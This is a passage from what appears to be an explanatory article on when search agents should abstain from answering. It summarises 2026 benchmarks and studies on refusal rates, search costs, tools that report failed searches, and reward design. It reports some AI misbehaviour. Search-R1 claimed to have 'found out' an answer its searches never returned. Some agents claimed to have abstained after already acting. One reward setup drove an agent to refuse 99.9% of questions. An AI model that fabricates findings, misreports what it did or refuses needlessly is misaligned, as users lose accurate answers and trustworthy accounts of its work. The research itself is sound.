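| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 47.4% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.8% | 24.0% | 58.7% | 39.9% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 47.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.6% | 17.0% | 64.2% | 35.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 68.8% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 74.6% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

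With search, nine of the ten models correctly refused less often, but eight also answered a smaller share of the unanswerable questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost about half of its correct refusals and almost half of its wrong answers, and most of those runs now ended with no reply.

The empty endings are partly due to the harness, which didn't prompt for a final response after the eighth search, so we can't tell whether these agents would have refused or guessed. The eight-search limit was also tight for long chains. Kimi K2.6 ended without a reply on 16% of two-step questions and 63% of five-step ones.

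All ten models did best on questions with false premises, which a retrieved page can contradict directly. They did worst on questions with missing context, where none refused correctly more than 12% of the time. Flaws were easiest to catch at the last step. Qwen3.5-397B refused correctly on 55% of questions with a flaw there, compared with about 30% when the flaw came earlier and a plausible next step followed it.

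When the models refused, they gave the right reason at least 85% of the time. GLM 5.1's main problem was that it rarely refused, though it correctly identified the flaw in 123 of its 125 refusals.

### Eight searches for an Olympic host

One question asks for the official language of the country that will host the 2050 edition of a major sports competition, which Eritrea first entered at the Sydney Games. The agent has to identify the competition as the Olympics, find the 2050 host and then look up the language. The first step is easy, but the second is impossible because nobody has chosen a host for 2050.

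Qwen3.6-27B used its eight searches on Olympic schedules, future hosts, and clues about countries and languages. Neither it nor DeepSeek V4 Pro returned an answer or a refusal. If the harness had forced an answer, the language given would have been a guess.

Kimi K2.6 correctly refused to answer a similar question that asked only for the host country. The two questions went to different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the general pattern. When the question also asks for the host's language, the agent has another fact to look for instead of stopping when it finds no host.

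Searching can also lead a model to accept a false premise. Without search, Kimi K2.5 recognised that Bo Jackson no longer plays for any team. With search, it found that he was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated this as being on the team, and answered the question.

### What searching does to abstention, and what it costs

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses mostly simpler questions, but half of its 1,188 are answerable, so the results show both the benefit and the harm of search. Across nine models, search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

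To compare these effects with their cost, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues calculate tokens per correctness:

cost of a question = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

tokens per correctness = total cost / number of correct responses

A response is correct if it gives the right answer to an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one. Suppose an agent gets five questions of each kind, and each token read counts as a quarter of a token written and each search as 500 tokens written. On each answerable question, the agent writes 300 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches once, for a total of 300 + 500 + 500 = 1,300. On each unanswerable one, it writes 600, reads 8,000 and searches four times, for a total of 4,600. If it answers four questions correctly and abstains on two unanswerable ones, it gives six correct responses for a total of 29,500, or about 4,900 each.

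If it instead abstained on all five unanswerable questions after one search, at 1,300 each, the total would be 13,000 for nine correct responses, or about 1,400 per correct response. Abstaining early lowers the total and adds correct responses.

At $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens, but the measure counts it as only 500. It therefore understates how much money excessive searching wastes.

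Even so, further searching has clear drawbacks. When Xie, Gopinath and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search for up to three turns, its accuracy over both kinds of question rose from 57.4% to 60.9%. Raising the limit to 19 turns brought no further gain and nearly doubled the cost per correct response. The model abstained on 52.3% of unanswerable questions without search, but on only 46.3% with the 19-turn limit.

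### Why failed searches are weak evidence of absence

A search can fail because the query was poor, because the index lacks the right document, or because the question has no answer. More failures make a poor query a less likely cause, but they don't help the agent tell a missing document from a question with no answer.

Suppose each query has a 40% chance of finding an answer that is in the index, and can't find one otherwise. With invented starting probabilities, Bayes' rule gives:

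| Situation | Before searching | After five failures |
|---|---|---|
| The index holds the answer | 60% | 10% |
| An answer exists, but not in the index | 20% | 45% |
| No answer exists | 20% | 45% |

After five failures, the agent has a good reason to stop using this source. But the failures don't help it tell whether no answer exists or the index lacks the answer, since the probability of each rose from 20% to 45%. The agent can report that it didn't find an answer, but it needs other evidence to say that there isn't one.

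A complete source can provide evidence that something does not exist. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase is missing from the top 20 search results, the answer remains unknown, but if it is missing from the official index of all titles, the answer is no. Even a complete index of the main track is not enough, because the paper could be in another track. Min and colleagues found that models often treated partial sources as if they covered the whole question.

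Evidence that a question has no answer can also come from a page that contradicts the premise or states that nobody knows the answer. Such pages are rare, because people mostly write about what they know. In Xie, Gopinath and colleagues' test, they made up 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions. Six models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the evidence they retrieved was of this kind, and 16% to 20% of the time when it all seemed to support an answer. Some of this difference may reflect the questions themselves, since a well-known false premise is easier to recognise and more likely to have a page correcting it.

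### A search tool that reports a miss

An empty result at least shows that the search failed. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test with made-up concepts, notes that web search often helps chatbots decline to answer, probably because it finds no matches. But many search tools return the closest passages they have, however irrelevant.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when the tool reports a failed search instead. They removed the pages containing the answers from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, so no search could find them. In one condition, the tool replaced its passages with a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information. In another, the message also suggested trying a different query or answering "unknown".

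The table shows how often agents abstained on 257 questions from Natural Questions. The last column shows how often they answered correctly from memory when the tool returned its usual passages.

| Agent | Abstained, usual passages | Abstained, message | Abstained, message and suggestion | Right from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% | 90.7% | 94.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 34.2% | 69.6% | 14.8% |
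| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 41.6% |
| Search-R1 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

The message worked very well for Qwen3-8B, which could answer few of the questions on its own. Search-R1 ignored the message and often made up a finding. For example, after four such messages in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" who Laertes' father was.

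Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also kept answering, but they were often right. Prompting Opus 5.5 to answer "unknown" when it lacked supporting evidence raised its abstention rate to 21.4%. Its share of right answers fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while its share of wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%, so the new abstentions mostly replaced correct answers.

Chandradevan and colleagues treat abstention as the desired outcome here because nothing in the index supported the answers. That makes sense for a user who needs a source. *LiveBrowseComp* instead recommends that an agent should keep a plausible answer when search finds no support for it, which suits a user who only wants the most likely answer. An agent can satisfy both users by giving the answer and labelling it as unverified.

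### What a useful ending contains

An agent that stops without an answer should report what it tried, what it found and what is missing. For the Olympic question, it could write that the competition is the Olympics, but nobody has chosen the 2050 host, so the language is unknown. If the index merely lacks a document, the agent should list its searches and the missing fact so that the user can try another source.

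*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying how business agents should behave, builds this distinction into the harness. It labels each required piece of evidence as found, searched for but not found, out of date, or unavailable because the lookup failed. If any piece is missing, the agent must name it and either abstain or pass the decision to a person. This prevents an agent from reporting that a facility has no capacity when the database query timed out. *PassiveQA* (2026) gives the model that writes the refusal a specific reason and a list of what the system has established. It also separates cases where the whole topic is missing from those where only the required detail is missing.

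Agents sometimes stop without explaining why. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. In each pair, the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took no harmful action but never explained the problem.

In another 2.6%, the agent claimed to have abstained after it had already acted. Liu, Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure, because refusing to rebook a flight doesn't help if the agent has already cancelled the old one. Late abstention matters less in search, where it wastes money but changes nothing the user owns.

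### Harnesses and training that accept only answers

If a harness accepts only answers, as BrowseConf does, an agent facing an impossible question must guess or keep searching until its budget runs out. In *What Benchmarks Don't Measure*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that training and tests create a "compliance bias" by treating it as correct to proceed with a task.

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this effect in search agents. It compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained to search using rewards for correct answers. Both were allowed to say "I don't know". On 80 questions, training raised accuracy from 41% to 51% but cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 19% to about 4%.

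Rewarding an agent for abstaining can make it abstain too often. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave an agent one point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. When they trained it from scratch, it abstained on 99.9% of questions. Early in training, the small but certain reward for abstaining is easier to get than the reward for a correct answer, which takes several searches.

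Their alternative makes the reward depend on the question. They first estimate p, the chance that an ordinary trained agent gets the question right, and start from a reward of

reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

The reward for abstaining starts at a value that depends on how often the agent gets the question right, and is then adjusted if the agent abstains more or less often than expected. With γ = 0.2, the starting reward is 0.45 points on a question the agent gets right 5% of the time, but only 0.02 points on one it gets right 90% of the time. Before the adjustment, abstaining has a higher expected score than answering only if the chance of being right is below about 25%.

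### Needless refusals against wrong answers

The table shows results for agents that had first learned to search from a stronger model's examples. "Wrong" is the share left after correct answers and abstentions are subtracted.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no abstention (γ = 0) | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Depends on the question (γ = 0.2) | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

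The variable reward avoided nearly 16 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost about two right ones, which is an improvement if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.15 points. The fixed reward left almost as many wrong answers as the variable reward and lost four more right ones. All the test questions had answers, though, so these results show how well the agent recognised its own limits, but not whether it could recognise a question that has no answer.

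Prompting can produce a similar trade-off without training. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues added examples of good abstentions to the prompts of six models. The average abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, probably a far larger share than most users ask. If a correct abstention is worth as much as a correct answer, the added examples help overall when more than 12% of questions are unanswerable.

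The same kind of check can reduce one agent's accuracy much more than another's. Chandradevan and colleagues had a language model reject irrelevant passages, so that the search tool reported a miss when none remained. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 12% to 57%. The tool also wrongly reported a miss on 34% of the answerable questions, but accuracy on those fell only from 28% to 27%, probably because the agent would have got most of them wrong anyway. Qwen3-32B received false reports about as often, and its accuracy fell from 32% to 24%.

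The ability to abstain also varies by model. In *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3 Flash acted correctly on 92% of the tasks it should have carried out but abstained correctly on only 44% of those it should not have. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77% and 79%. Averaged over the 17 models, the scores were 81% for acting and 59% for abstaining.
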